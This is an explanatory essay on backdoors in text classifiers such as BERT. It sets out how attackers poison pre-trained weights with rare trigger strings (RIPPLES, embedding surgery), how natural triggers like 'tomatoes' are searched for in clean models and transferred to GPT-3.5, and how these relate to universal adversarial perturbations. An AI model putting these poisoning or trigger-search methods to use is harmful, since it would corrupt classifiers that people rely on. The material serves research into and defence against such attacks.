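# Natural backdoors in sentiment classifiers trained on clean data

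## Sentiment classifiers and planted backdoors

A natural backdoor is a short, fixed word or phrase that makes a text classifier give the same answer on most inputs, although nobody tampered with the classifier's training. In image classifiers, the term also covers small patches of pixels and other fixed changes to a picture. The idea comes from computer security, and researchers first used "backdoor" for a weakness that an attacker deliberately builds into a model. They later found similar weaknesses in models that nobody had attacked. In the main study of these, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 ordinary models from the internet: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two tools for analysing program code. In one of the text classifiers, the single word "tomatoes" was enough to change the label of most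 positive film reviews to negative.

### How a sentiment classifier works

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. The classifier takes in a review, returns a probability for each label, and predicts the label with the higher probability. Researchers measure its accuracy, the share of reviews it labels correctly, on a test set of labelled reviews that were not used in training.

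Most of the classifiers in this literature are transformers, neural networks that process all the words of a text together, so that each word's internal representation depends on the words around it. Google's BERT is the usual example. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the model first splits a text into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 30,000. A lookup table then gives each token a vector, called its embedding. In the smaller version of BERT, which has 110 million parameters, twelve layers update these vectors. Every input begins with a special marker, whose final vector of 768 numbers serves as a summary of the whole text. The output layer multiplies this summary by one row of weights per label and converts the results into probabilities. With two labels, the output layer adds 1,536 weights to the 110 million. A word inserted into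 a review gets its embedding from the same table as any other word, and it can affect the summary vector from any position.

Training happens in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses unlabelled text. For BERT, this was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them, and adjusts the network until it predicts the original tokens well from their context. It also trains the network to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. The result is a general-purpose language model that cannot yet classify reviews.

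The second stage, fine-tuning, starts from those parameters, adds the output layer and continues training on labelled reviews. Each step changes all the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the correct label. Devlin and colleagues say that fine-tuning takes at most an hour on a single specialised processor for any of their tasks. After fine-tuning on about 67,000 labelled examples, the smaller BERT reached 93.5% accuracy on a standard sentiment test. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), a survey of the field, still lists sentiment analysis among the tasks to which BERT adapts with little more than a small extra layer.

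### Two meanings of "pre-trained"

The phrase "pre-trained model" has two senses in this literature, and readers who confuse them will misjudge the experimental results. Devlin and colleagues use it for the network after the first stage of training, before it is trained on labelled reviews. Tao and colleagues use it for a classifier that someone else has already fine-tuned and made available for download.

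Their text classifiers come from the collection that accompanies TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for testing language models against manipulated inputs. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, offer 82 "pre-trained models" so that researchers can compare attacks on the same targets. According to the model card for one of them, the developers fine-tuned the standard BERT weights on film reviews for five passes through the data, cut each input off at 128 tokens, and reached 89.1% accuracy. The classifiers are small and now old, and TextAttack has updated only one of the 82 since May 2021, but people who need a quick sentiment label can still download them from Hugging Face and use them as they are.

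### The datasets

The experiments repeatedly use four labelled text datasets. IMDB, which Andrew Maas and colleagues introduced in 2011, contains film reviews from the website of that name and has a test set of 25,000. Rotten Tomatoes, from Bo Pang and Lillian Lee's 2005 work, contains much shorter film reviews and has a test set of only 1,066. Richard Socher and colleagues at Stanford produced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) in 2013. Its two-label version, SST-2, supplies the 67,000 training examples mentioned above. AG News, which Xiang Zhang, Junbo Zhao and Yann LeCun used in 2015, is labelled by four news topics instead of sentiment, so it is a useful check on whether a finding holds outside film reviews.

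Tao and colleagues tested five classifiers for IMDB, five for Rotten Tomatoes and four for AG News. SST is relevant mainly to the work on planted backdoors.

How to interpret a claim about a "one-word trigger" depends on the length of the text. An SST-2 sentence averages around 11 words, so one inserted word makes up about a twelfth of the classifier's input. In a full-length IMDB review, the same word makes up far less of the input.

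### How an attacker plants a backdoor

A planted backdoor is a trigger that an attacker builds into a model by tampering with its training data, training procedure or weights. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so its accuracy on a test set doesn't reveal the backdoor. When the trigger is present, the model returns the label the attacker chose, called the target class, largely regardless of the rest of the text. In the simplest method, the attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and gives them the target label. Tianyu Gu and colleagues did this to image classifiers in 2017, using a small coloured square as the trigger.

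Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) studied a harder case with text in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. The attacker publishes a poisoned language model, and the victim downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean, correctly labelled data. The trigger must still work after fine-tuning, which the attacker does not control.

The triggers were five strings, "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", all rare in a large corpus of books. A common word such as "the" would activate the backdoor on ordinary texts and reveal it, and fine-tuning would probably overwrite the backdoor. A rare string rarely appears in the victim's reviews, so fine-tuning leaves its embedding almost unchanged. The poisoned classifier gave a test sentence criticizing a "lifeless movie" a 0.10% probability of being positive. Inserting "cf" before "lifeless" raised the probability to 100%.

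The difficulty is that fine-tuning tends to undo the poisoning. Write P for the poisoning loss, which is low when the model gives triggered inputs the target label, and F for the victim's fine-tuning loss, which is low when the model labels ordinary reviews correctly. A fine-tuning step of size η moves the weights θ by −η∇F(θ), and to a first approximation this changes P by −η∇P(θ)·∇F(θ). When the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, P goes up, and the backdoor weakens. Kurita and colleagues therefore trained the poisoned weights to minimise

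P(θ) + λ·max(0, −∇P(θ)·∇F(θ)),

where the second term is a penalty for exactly that conflict and λ sets its strength. An attacker who lacks the victim's data can estimate F on a similar public dataset.

They combined this with what they call embedding surgery. Before poisoning the model, they pick ten words strongly associated with the target label (such as "good", "best" and "wonderful" for positive sentiment), average the embeddings of those words in a fine-tuned model, and replace the trigger's vector in the lookup table with that average. The string "cf" then starts out with a representation that the network already associates with praise. The full method is called RIPPLES.

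The table gives their results on SST-2, with "positive" as the target label. The flip rate is the share of negative sentences that the classifier labels positive once they contain a trigger. "Standard" fine-tuning uses a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32 examples; "harsher" fine-tuning uses a rate of 0.00005 and batches of 8.

| Weights the victim starts from | Flip rate, standard | Accuracy, standard | Flip rate, harsher | Accuracy, harsher |
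|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean BERT | 4.2% | 92.9% | 6.3% | 90.9% |
| Simple poisoning, attacker has the victim's data | 100% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 89.5% |
| RIPPLES, attacker has the victim's data | 100% | 92.3% | 63.1% | 90.7% |
| Simple poisoning, attacker has only IMDB | 14.5% | 83.1% | 10.3% | 76.6% |
| RIPPLES, attacker has only IMDB | 100% | 92.2% | 52.8% | 90.1% |

With standard settings, RIPPLES gives the attacker complete control and lowers accuracy by less than one point, a drop that a user would be unlikely to notice. The position of the trigger in the sentence made no difference. The names of five technology companies, including Nvidia and Airbnb, worked as well as gibberish triggers.

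The backdoor does not always survive fine-tuning at full strength. Harsher settings cut the flip rate to between a half and two thirds. On a spam-detection task, RIPPLES reached a flip rate of only 57.8%, even when the attacker had the victim's data. Kurita and colleagues conjecture that spam emails contain such clear evidence of spam that a few odd strings cannot outweigh it.

In the first row of the table, a clean model labels only 4.2% of negative sentences positive when they contain the same strings. That is no more than expected from a classifier that gets about 7% of sentences wrong anyway, so any effect "cf" has comes from the attack.

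### Attack success rate and what it counts

Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that receive the target label. Omar (2023) notes in the survey *Backdoor Learning for NLP* that they generally report it alongside accuracy on clean inputs. This definition does not specify which inputs to count, and the choice can change the rate considerably.

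Kurita and colleagues count only sentences whose true label differs from the target, so they call their measure a flip rate. Tao and colleagues measure their text triggers on the whole test set. If the target is "negative", every review that was already negative counts as a success, even though the trigger did not need to change its label.

If a test set has 25,000 reviews, the size of IMDB's, half positive and half negative, a classifier that makes almost no mistakes would have a "success rate" of 50% with no trigger. If the classifier labels 90% of the reviews negative, or 22,500, when a trigger is added to every review, 12,500 of those were negative already. The trigger has therefore flipped 10,000 of the 12,500 positive reviews, or 80%.

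More generally, let A be the success rate over all inputs, π the share of inputs whose true label is the target, and a the share of those that still receive the target label with the trigger in place. The flip rate f on the remaining inputs, the victim class or classes, is then

f = (A − πa) / (1 − π).

With two equal classes and a = 1, a success rate of 90% gives f = 80%. With four equal classes, as one might assume for AG News, it gives f of about 87%. The gap between the success rate and f narrows as the number of classes grows, so a given success rate overstates the effect of a trigger more for a sentiment classifier than for a model with many labels.

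Real classifiers make errors on both labels, which makes the trigger's effect harder to infer from the overall rate. If the errors of the IMDB model with 89.1% accuracy fell evenly on the two labels, it would recognise about 89% of negative reviews without any trigger. A trigger for "negative" should, if anything, raise that share, so a lies between 0.89 and 1. An overall rate of 90% then means that between 80% and 91% of positive reviews come out negative. About 11% would have done so anyway, so the trigger accounts for roughly 69 to 80 percentage points.

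Tao and colleagues describe their best-known result as the word "tomatoes" being able to flip 90% of all the test samples. If the two labels are equally common, no trigger can flip much more than half of a test set, because the other half already has the target label. The claim probably means that 90% of the reviews end up labelled negative, and that about 80% of the positive ones changed, which is still a very large effect for one word.

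### Triggers without an attacker

In the attack with "cf", the attacker chose the trigger first and then changed the weights to fit it. An attacker can also leave an existing model's weights fixed and search for words that already control its answers. Kurita and colleagues note this reversal when comparing their attack with earlier work on adversarial triggers. This search requires only a copy of the model and a few example reviews, without access to training data or a poisoned download.

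In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, the 2024 conference version of the main study, Tao, Cheng and colleagues ask, "Can backdoor attacks only be realized through poisoning?" For a sentiment classifier, the question is whether an ordinary word can work as strongly as a planted trigger such as "cf" without anyone having planted it. Answering this requires experiments.

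## What counts as a natural backdoor

Many inserted words change a sentiment classifier's label, sometimes correctly. Putting "not" in front of "good" makes a favourable sentence unfavourable, so the classifier should switch its label. A definition of a natural backdoor has to separate such changes from those caused by a word like "tomatoes", which gives a reader almost no information about the film. Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by four properties: functionality, exploitability, trigger uniformity and human perception stability.

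### The four properties

Functionality means that the model does its ordinary job well. Write f for the model, x for an input and y for its correct label. The loss L(f(x), y) measures how badly the model did on that input. With cross-entropy, the usual choice, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to y. It is zero for a certain and correct answer and grows as that probability falls. Functionality requires a small average loss over ordinary inputs:

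E[L(f(x), y)] ≤ η,

where E stands for the average and η for a small threshold. Without this condition, a broken classifier that labels every review negative would have a backdoor for every word in the dictionary.

Exploitability means that an input with the trigger gets the target label. Uniformity means that the same trigger works on most inputs of the victim class, so the attacker does not have to compute a new change for each review. One formula covers both. Treat the trigger as a function g that turns an input into an altered input. For text, g usually inserts a fixed string of words. Then, averaging over inputs of the victim class,

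E[L(f(g(x)), yₜ)] ≤ τ,

where yₜ is the target label and τ another small threshold. Uniformity comes in because g stays the same for all the inputs in the average. For a trigger that should work on every class, the average runs over all inputs.

A low average loss under the formula implies a high attack success rate, but a trigger can have a high success rate and still exceed a strict loss threshold. With two labels, a review that the trigger fails to flip has a target probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss is τ, then at most τ/0.69 of the reviews can fail to flip, so a τ of 0.14 guarantees that about 80% of them flip. Now suppose 90% of reviews flip with near certainty, but the model gives the target label a probability of only 0.1% on the rest. Each of those has a loss of 6.9, so they alone bring the average to 0.69. Tao and colleagues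 use the success rate in their experiments.

Human perception stability concerns the reader. Tao and colleagues imagine a function f⁽ʰ⁾ that labels inputs as a person would, and require that adding the trigger rarely changes its answer:

E[L(f⁽ʰ⁾(g(x)), f⁽ʰ⁾(x))] ≤ γ.

The reader may well notice the trigger. In the 2024 version, Tao and colleagues give the example of a small yellow patch on a photograph, which anyone can see but does not change what the photograph shows. Requiring only that the content stay the same is weaker than the usual requirement for adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model err), which is that a person should not see the change at all. Only the weaker requirement is workable for text, since a stray word in a review is nearly always visible.

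This last formula averages over all inputs, but the damage happens in the victim class. If a trigger for "negative" changes a human's verdict on 20% of positive reviews and on no negative ones, the average over a balanced test set is only 10%, which understates the trigger's effect on human judgment in the victim class by half. Averaging over the victim class would be better here too.

### Counting words instead of asking a reader

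Nobody can write down f⁽ʰ⁾, and a program that tries out thousands of candidate triggers cannot stop to ask a person about each. Tao and colleagues therefore give a second, practical definition, which keeps the conditions on the model but replaces the human judge with a limit on how far the trigger moves the input:

Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β.

Here h converts an input into the form being compared, Φ is a distance between two such forms, and β is the largest distance allowed. The notation is general mostly to accommodate images, where one may want to count altered pixels or compare overall style. For inserted text, h can leave the review unchanged, and the distance is the number of added words, so inserting "tomatoes" gives a distance of one. The text triggers that Tao and colleagues report have at most ten words, so ten is a reasonable value for β. They count substituted words in the same way.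 Counting words doesn't work for triggers that paraphrase a whole sentence, so they suggest measuring fluency or grammatical errors instead.

Tao and colleagues use the distance as a stand-in for human judgement, but it sometimes fails in their own image experiments. They accept a natural trigger if it is no larger than the matching planted one. One planted attack, called composite, replaces half of a picture with half of another, so under this rule, natural triggers can also replace half of a picture. On 20 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such triggers succeeded 99.95% of the time on average. Tao and colleagues call this unsurprising, because half an image from another class will very likely flip the result. A person looking at the same picture might change their answer too, in which case the trigger meets the practical definition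 but not the one based on human judgement.

A limit on the number of inserted words can allow edits that change a review's sentiment and exclude edits that don't. Inserting "not" adds only one word but can reverse a review. Sixty words about the cinema's seats would exceed any sensible limit, even though readers would ignore them when judging the sentiment.

### Hard cases

"Tomatoes" is the easy case. In Tao and colleagues' example, the reviewer calls the film "just so beautiful, in every sense", and the word appears near the end, after a remark that the film is a mood piece. A reader would take it for a slip. The word is perhaps not perfectly neutral, since people throw tomatoes at bad performers, but no one would let it outweigh a paragraph of praise. A human would still label the review positive, so the model's change of label is an error.

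The second printed example, a trigger for "positive", is harder to judge. It puts the words "compelling refreshing refreshing" in front of a review that says "ultimately, the film never recovers from the clumsy cliché" at its centre and goes on to fault the lead actress. A human would still call the review negative, and "ultimately" helps because it lets the added words read as a concession that the film has some good qualities but fails in the end. The trigger therefore probably meets the human condition on this review. However, the added words are praise, which is a good reason to think a review positive, so the model should move towards "positive", but not as far as it does.

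Three added words can be enough to change a crude classifier's verdict. Suppose the classifier gives the review a 5% probability of being positive, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that each added word is three times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and that the classifier treats the words as independent evidence. It multiplies the odds by three for each word, or by 27 in all, which gives odds of 27 to 19 and a 59% probability of "positive". This classifier has no hidden or strange mechanism, but it counts the second "refreshing" as new evidence, which a human reader would not. The original review has only 29 words, so three more make up about a tenth of the text. Whether a trigger leaves human judgement stable depends on the reviews as much as on the trigger, and the same three words might well change a human's verdict on a milder review (one that says "not for everyone",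 for example).

A similar difficulty comes up with images. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes tennis balls as a "natural backdoor" in models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make the model label it "tennis ball". But the picture then does contain a tennis ball. The label is a poor choice of main object, which is a different mistake from naming something that isn't there.

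A classifier that sorts posts into "hateful" and "not hateful" might label almost any post hateful when a certain slur is inserted. If the slur turns a friendly message to a neighbour into an insult, a human moderator would change the label too, so the trigger fails the stability condition and the model is right. If the post reports abuse that the writer suffered, or argues against using such words, the moderator would probably keep "not hateful", and the model is wrong. The slur counts as a natural backdoor only if posts of this second kind make up nearly all inputs, which is unlikely on an ordinary platform. The definition also assumes a single human function f⁽ʰ⁾, but moderators may disagree about posts like these.

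The last case is a whole sentence of condemnation. Adding "This is the worst film I have ever seen" to a favourable review makes the review contradict itself. Some readers would call it negative and others would call it confused, but few would keep "positive" without hesitation, so a model that answers "negative" has made no clear mistake. Yet the added sentence is nine words long, so it passes a ten-word limit. An earlier attack that Tao and colleagues cite used the trigger sentence "I watched this 3D movie last weekend", which is about as long but carries no opinion. A clean model that changed its label because of that sentence would plainly be wrong, but word count hardly distinguishes the two sentences.

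Applying the practical definition to text therefore requires a further rule about what the added words mean. Sun's rule for attackers who plant triggers, from *Natural Backdoor Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), forbids negations, replacing a word with its opposite, and adding a sentence that bears on the task. The same rule, applied to triggers found in clean models, would keep "tomatoes" and exclude the sentence of condemnation. It would also exclude "compelling refreshing refreshing", one of the two text examples Tao and colleagues chose to illustrate natural backdoors.

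Program code offers a cleaner test than prose because consistently renaming a variable does not change what the program does. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for new variable and function names that act as natural triggers in models that analyse code. If a new name makes a model report a faulty program as sound, the model cannot be responding to a real change in the program's behaviour. Changing the words in a review can change its sentiment, so someone has to read the altered reviews to check whether it did.

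### Natural by history, not by behaviour

Neither definition depends on who made the trigger work, and Tao and colleagues intend this. A flaw in ordinary software is a vulnerability whether a saboteur planted it or a programmer introduced it by mistake, and they want the same to hold for models. They distinguish planted backdoors from natural ones only afterwards, by looking at the model's history.

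Two models could therefore have identical weights and behave identically, even though one had a planted backdoor and the other a natural one. An experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues comes close to an example. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged, so the labels were still correct. A model trained on this dataset was biased towards predicting "cat" whenever a hat appeared. This backdoor was planted, since they altered the pictures to create it. If someone had happened to collect many photographs of cats in hats, the dataset could have been much the same, but the backdoor would have been natural. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that was already in the data.

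Calling a backdoor "natural" is a claim about the model's history, so testing only the finished model can provide only circumstantial evidence for it. For the models in the main study, the claim rests on where they came from. Tao and colleagues describe them as legitimate models from trusted sources, such as the official website of PyTorch, a widely used programming library. That is reasonable, but it relies on trust in the publishers rather than on a measurement.

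### Whether natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones

Tao and colleagues claim that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones "because both can be equally exploited". Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A backdoor is dangerous because someone can add a fixed trigger to an input and get the label they want.
2. Ordinary models have such triggers, and an attacker who has the model and a few inputs can find them.
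3. These triggers work about as reliably as planted ones and are no more conspicuous.
4. How the trigger came to work makes no difference to the person using it.

Conclusion: a natural backdoor is as dangerous as a planted one.

The second premise is well supported for downloadable sentiment classifiers. Tao and colleagues found triggers in every text model they searched, and 40 reviews were enough to find them in the film-review models.

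Their best evidence for the third premise comes from images. A natural patch covering 0.9% of the picture, about 22 by 22 pixels, made one clean model give the target label to 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs. The planted patch they compare it with covers 4.6%, about 48 by 48 pixels. They infer that the natural trigger is easier to exploit, but whoever planted the larger patch chose its size and might have managed with a smaller one. The same objection applies to their text examples, where the planted triggers are six and eight words long and the natural ones are one and three. Planted triggers do not have to be long, since Kurita and colleagues needed only the string "cf".

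The third premise, that natural backdoors are as serious as planted ones, holds up poorly for code models. Chen and colleagues repeat it in their abstract, but their measurements don't support it. In three models that judge whether code has a security flaw, planted triggers succeeded close to 100% of the time, while natural triggers succeeded between 3% and 74% of the time, depending on the model and the label the attacker wanted. The paper concludes that natural backdoors are weaker but still a threat, which fits these results better than the claim in the abstract.

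One objection is that the attacker needs access to the model to search for a trigger. Tao and colleagues explicitly assume this access, and anyone can get it for a classifier that is free to download. Planting a backdoor also requires access, but at an earlier stage, and the attacker may never need to see the finished model, as the "cf" attack showed. A company that trains its own classifier on clean data and keeps it private is better protected against a search than a user of a public one, but the protection is incomplete. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate OpenAI's GPT-3.5, searched the imitation for triggers and tried them on the original. They report that natural triggers can transfer this way. The objection limits the claim mainly to public models and to private ones that an attacker can imitate well.

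The other objection is that the attacker cannot choose the trigger freely. Someone who plants a backdoor picks the phrase and can keep it secret. In the worked example of *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the phrase is "Quartz ledger:", which a tester would have to guess to find. An attacker searching a clean model has to use whatever words work, however odd they look in a review, and the model's owner can run the same search. The attacker may not be able to choose the target label either. On CodeBERT, one of the three flaw-detecting models that Chen and colleagues tried, natural triggers succeeded 57% of the time when the target was one label and only 18% when it was the other.

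Being unable to choose the trigger matters less to an attacker who only wants a wrong label on a text that no person will read. But a natural trigger can be an ordinary word that innocent users also type, a risk that an attacker who plants a backdoor can avoid by picking a rare string. When Chen and colleagues changed a variable's name from "path" to "filename", an insecure piece of code rose from sixth to second place in a code-search model's results. The word "filename" appears in 3.66% of the samples in the Python dataset they checked. The claim that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones is thus most plausible when a public classifier runs without human readers and the attacker will accept any trigger that works. An attacker who needs to choose a secret, reliable phrase still has to plant it.

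### Other uses of the term

Some researchers use "natural backdoor" for backdoors that are planted in the sense used here. Sun, whose work also goes by the title *Natural Backdoor Attack on Text Data*, uses "natural" for triggers that read naturally, but the model is still trained on poisoned data. He trained BERT on poisoned film reviews from SST-2 with the triggers "wow!", "oh my god!" and "kidding me!". The triggers worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 92.85% to 92.02%. A grammar checker caught almost all the gibberish triggers of earlier attacks, and Sun expects exclamations like these to get past it.

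In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) apply the term "natural backdoor" to photographs. They wanted to study everyday objects as triggers without staging thousands of pictures, so they looked for objects that already appear beside many others in ImageNet and Open Images, another large photo collection. Their program links two objects if they appear together in enough pictures, then picks out the best-connected ones, such as jeans, chairs and wheels. The pictures are real, but someone still has to change the labels to create the backdoor. To make a pencil the trigger for "chair", someone would relabel every picture of a table with a pencil on it as a chair.

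In their control experiment on Open Images, models trained with the correct labels gave the target label to 0% of the pictures containing the trigger object. After relabelling, they gave it to 68% of those pictures, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79% to 72%. The objects were already in the data but didn't trigger the target label until someone tampered with the labels, so these backdoors are planted rather than natural.

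The tennis ball example from Khaddaj and colleagues is closer to the sense of "natural backdoor" used here, because nobody altered the training data. The 2024 version of the main study replaces the 2022 term "natural backdoors" with "inherent backdoors," but the meaning is the same.

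## Natural backdoors and universal adversarial perturbations

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) described a single, barely visible pattern that changes an image classifier's answer on most photographs when added to them. Nobody had tampered with the classifiers. This is similar enough to a natural backdoor to raise the question of whether the main study found something new or renamed a known weakness. The answer is different for images and for text.

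### One small change for most images

Earlier adversarial attacks computed a new change for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for one change that works on nearly all of them. Write k(x) for the label that the classifier gives to an image x, where x is a long list of pixel values. A universal adversarial perturbation is a list v of the same length that satisfies two conditions:

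‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ.

The first condition limits the size of the change, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure in two ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and they limit it to 10 on a scale of about 250. The L2 norm is the length of v (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and they limit it to 2,000, where an average image has a length of about 50,000. Both limits are about 4% of the norm of a typical image. The second condition is that the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes, must be at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.2, the rate must be at least 80%.

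Their algorithm starts with v at zero and goes through a set of sample images. If v already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. If not, it finds the smallest further change to v that would change the label, and adds it to v. When v exceeds the limit, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest list of values within the limit, which for L∞ means capping the magnitude of every value at 10. It repeats the pass until the fooling rate is high enough.

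Perturbations computed from 10,000 sample images under the L∞ limit fooled six ImageNet classifiers on between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, which cover at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. The perturbations also carry over between networks. One computed for VGG-19 changed more than 53% of labels on each of the other five, and the lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39.2%.

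Retraining on perturbed images made the VGG-F network only a little more robust to universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the network for five more passes on data in which about half the images carried a universal perturbation and kept their correct labels. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. After a second round of retraining, the rate was 80.0%.

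### Two explanations

On the CaffeNet network, a random perturbation of length 2,000 changed about 10% of labels, while the universal perturbation of the same length changed 85%. To see why, let r be the shortest step that takes a given image across the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all images where the classifier's label changes. Only a small part of a random vector points along r, so a random step has to be about √d times as long as r to cross the boundary, where d is the number of pixel values. For these images, √d·‖r‖ is about 20,000. Since d is roughly 150,000, √d is about 390, and r is only about 50 long. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 is thus 40 times as long as r, but a tenth as long as a random step would have to be.

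Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues infer that the boundary faces similar directions around different images. To check this, they computed r for many images, scaled each to length one, and measured how many independent directions these steps covered. A few directions accounted for most of the steps. A random vector of length 2,000 within the 100 main directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a vector drawn from the whole space. Shared directions therefore explain a good part of the effect, and searching for the best one among them explains the rest.

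The other explanation starts from what the model has learned. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial perturbations are features, meaning patterns that help predict labels in the data, although people cannot make sense of them. Chaoning Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to universal perturbations in 2020. On their account, the perturbation contains the dominant features and the photograph acts as noise. I see no conflict between this and the geometric account in the simplest case, a linear classifier. It multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the list of weights is both the feature it detects and the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary.

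### From pixels to words

None of this transfers directly to reviews, because words are discrete and can't be changed by 4% as an image can. One could add a small vector to a word's embedding, but the result would usually match no entry in the lookup table, so nobody could type it. An image also has a fixed number of pixels, so v has to alter existing values, whereas a review can get longer. In the 2022 version of their study, Tao and colleagues point out that insertion is the only kind of text trigger they categorize that has no counterpart in images.

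A reader can usually see the change as well, although some planted backdoors use invisible zero-width characters or lookalike letters from other alphabets.

In spite of these differences, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, call their word triggers "a new form of universal adversarial perturbation". They look for a short sequence of tokens a that minimises

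E[L(ỹ, f(a; t))],

where t is an input text, a; t is the same text with the trigger in front, ỹ is the label the attacker wants, and L is the loss. This is the quantity that Tao and colleagues require to be small for a natural backdoor, with "put a in front" as the trigger function g. Wallace and colleagues took sentiment classifiers trained in the normal way and found triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes", which turns favourable reviews negative.

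They also used a list of sentiment words to keep terms like "amazing" out of the search. Like Sun's rule for planted triggers, the list would presumably exclude "compelling refreshing refreshing", which Tao and colleagues give as an example of a natural backdoor. So a phrase that its discoverers call a universal perturbation fits the definition of a natural backdoor better than that example does.

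Both explanations are useful for understanding word triggers. In a classifier like BERT, the output layer is linear, so with two labels the choice depends only on how far the summary vector lies along one direction, the difference between the two rows of output weights. The boundary is exactly flat at this last step, and a successful trigger is a word that pushes the summary vector the same way in most reviews. This does not explain why a word like "tomatoes" pushes so hard.

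Simple addition of evidence is not enough to explain how one inserted word can flip a classification. Suppose a classifier averaged a score over all the words, and a favourable review of n words had an average score of m. Inserting a word with score w would make the new average (nm + w)/(n + 1), which is negative only if w is below −nm. In a review of 127 words, the trigger would have to count more than 127 times as strongly as the average word, in the opposite direction. A transformer can instead let one word dominate its summary of the review. We would expect this under the feature account, with the trigger as the signal and the review as the noise. An easy test is to give the classifier the trigger alone. If the trigger is a dominant feature, the model should return the target label with high confidence.

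### Does the target label separate them?

Tao and colleagues accept that natural backdoors and universal adversarial perturbations have much in common, since both concern weaknesses of normally trained models and both require one change to work on many inputs. But they say a universal perturbation differs in that it has no particular target label, stays within an L∞ limit on each pixel value, and acts only on the input itself rather than, for example, on the style of a picture.

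The original definition has no target and requires only that labels change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found, however, that their perturbations sent most images to a few "dominant" labels, which no one had specified. Choosing the label in advance is a small further step, and others had taken it before the main study. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) cites work on class-discriminative perturbations. In the 2024 version, Tao and colleagues cite two papers for the claim that universal perturbations have no target, but one of them is *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, by Philipp Benz and colleagues.

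The lack of a target affects the fooling rate, because a trigger cannot flip inputs that already have the target label. For an accurate classifier with K equally common classes, even a perfect trigger has a fooling rate of (K − 1)/K, which is 99.9% for ImageNet's 1,000 classes but 50% for a sentiment classifier. If "tomatoes" flips about 80% of positive reviews, as estimated earlier, its fooling rate is only about 40%, so the best-known natural backdoor would not meet the original definition's requirement of fooling "most" inputs.

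I think this only reflects a weakness of the measure when it is applied to two classes. A linear classifier with two labels computes a score w·x + b and chooses the label by its sign. Adding v to the input changes every score by the same amount, w·v, so a single v can flip labels in only one direction. Every universal perturbation of such a model therefore has a target label, whether or not anyone chose it. The flip rate avoids this problem, and Wallace and colleagues in effect use it when they measure a trigger for "negative" only on positive reviews.

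### Size, visibility and the kind of change

The L∞ limit is a common choice, but not part of the definition. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allow other norms, and they report fooling rates between 82.0% and 90.3% with an L2 limit of 2,000. That limit allows a visible patch. A square of 22 by 22 pixels, the size of the natural patch trigger described earlier, has 1,452 colour values. Changing each value by about 52 on the 255-point scale keeps the L2 norm below 2,000. A patch with stronger contrast would exceed the limit, but its norm would be at most a few times larger.

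Tom Brown and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that a conspicuous sticker can make an image classifier output whatever label the attacker chooses, in many different scenes. Wallace and colleagues cite that work as a universal attack, alongside the original perturbations.

Tao and colleagues count natural "blend" triggers, which mix a fixed pattern into the whole picture, as natural backdoors, but researchers who study adversarial perturbations could fairly call them targeted universal perturbations with a generous size limit. Blend triggers belong to one of the four classes of image trigger in the main study, the class with a limit on the largest change to any pixel (an L∞ limit). In the planted version, the pattern's share of the mix is at most 0.2, so no pixel value changes by more than about 51, five times the limit of 10 for the original perturbations. On 20 clean CIFAR-10 models,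 natural blend triggers had an average success rate of 86.39%.

The last difference holds up better. A filter that turns photographs grey changes a red car a lot and a grey road hardly at all, so no fixed list v can reproduce it. Natural filter triggers succeeded 67.99% of the time on average on the same 20 models. Some other natural triggers change their position and pattern from picture to picture according to a fixed rule, so they do not fit the form x + v either. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) makes the same distinction among planted backdoors. Some of them work like universal perturbations, but those that respond to the meaning of an input or to a physical object do not.

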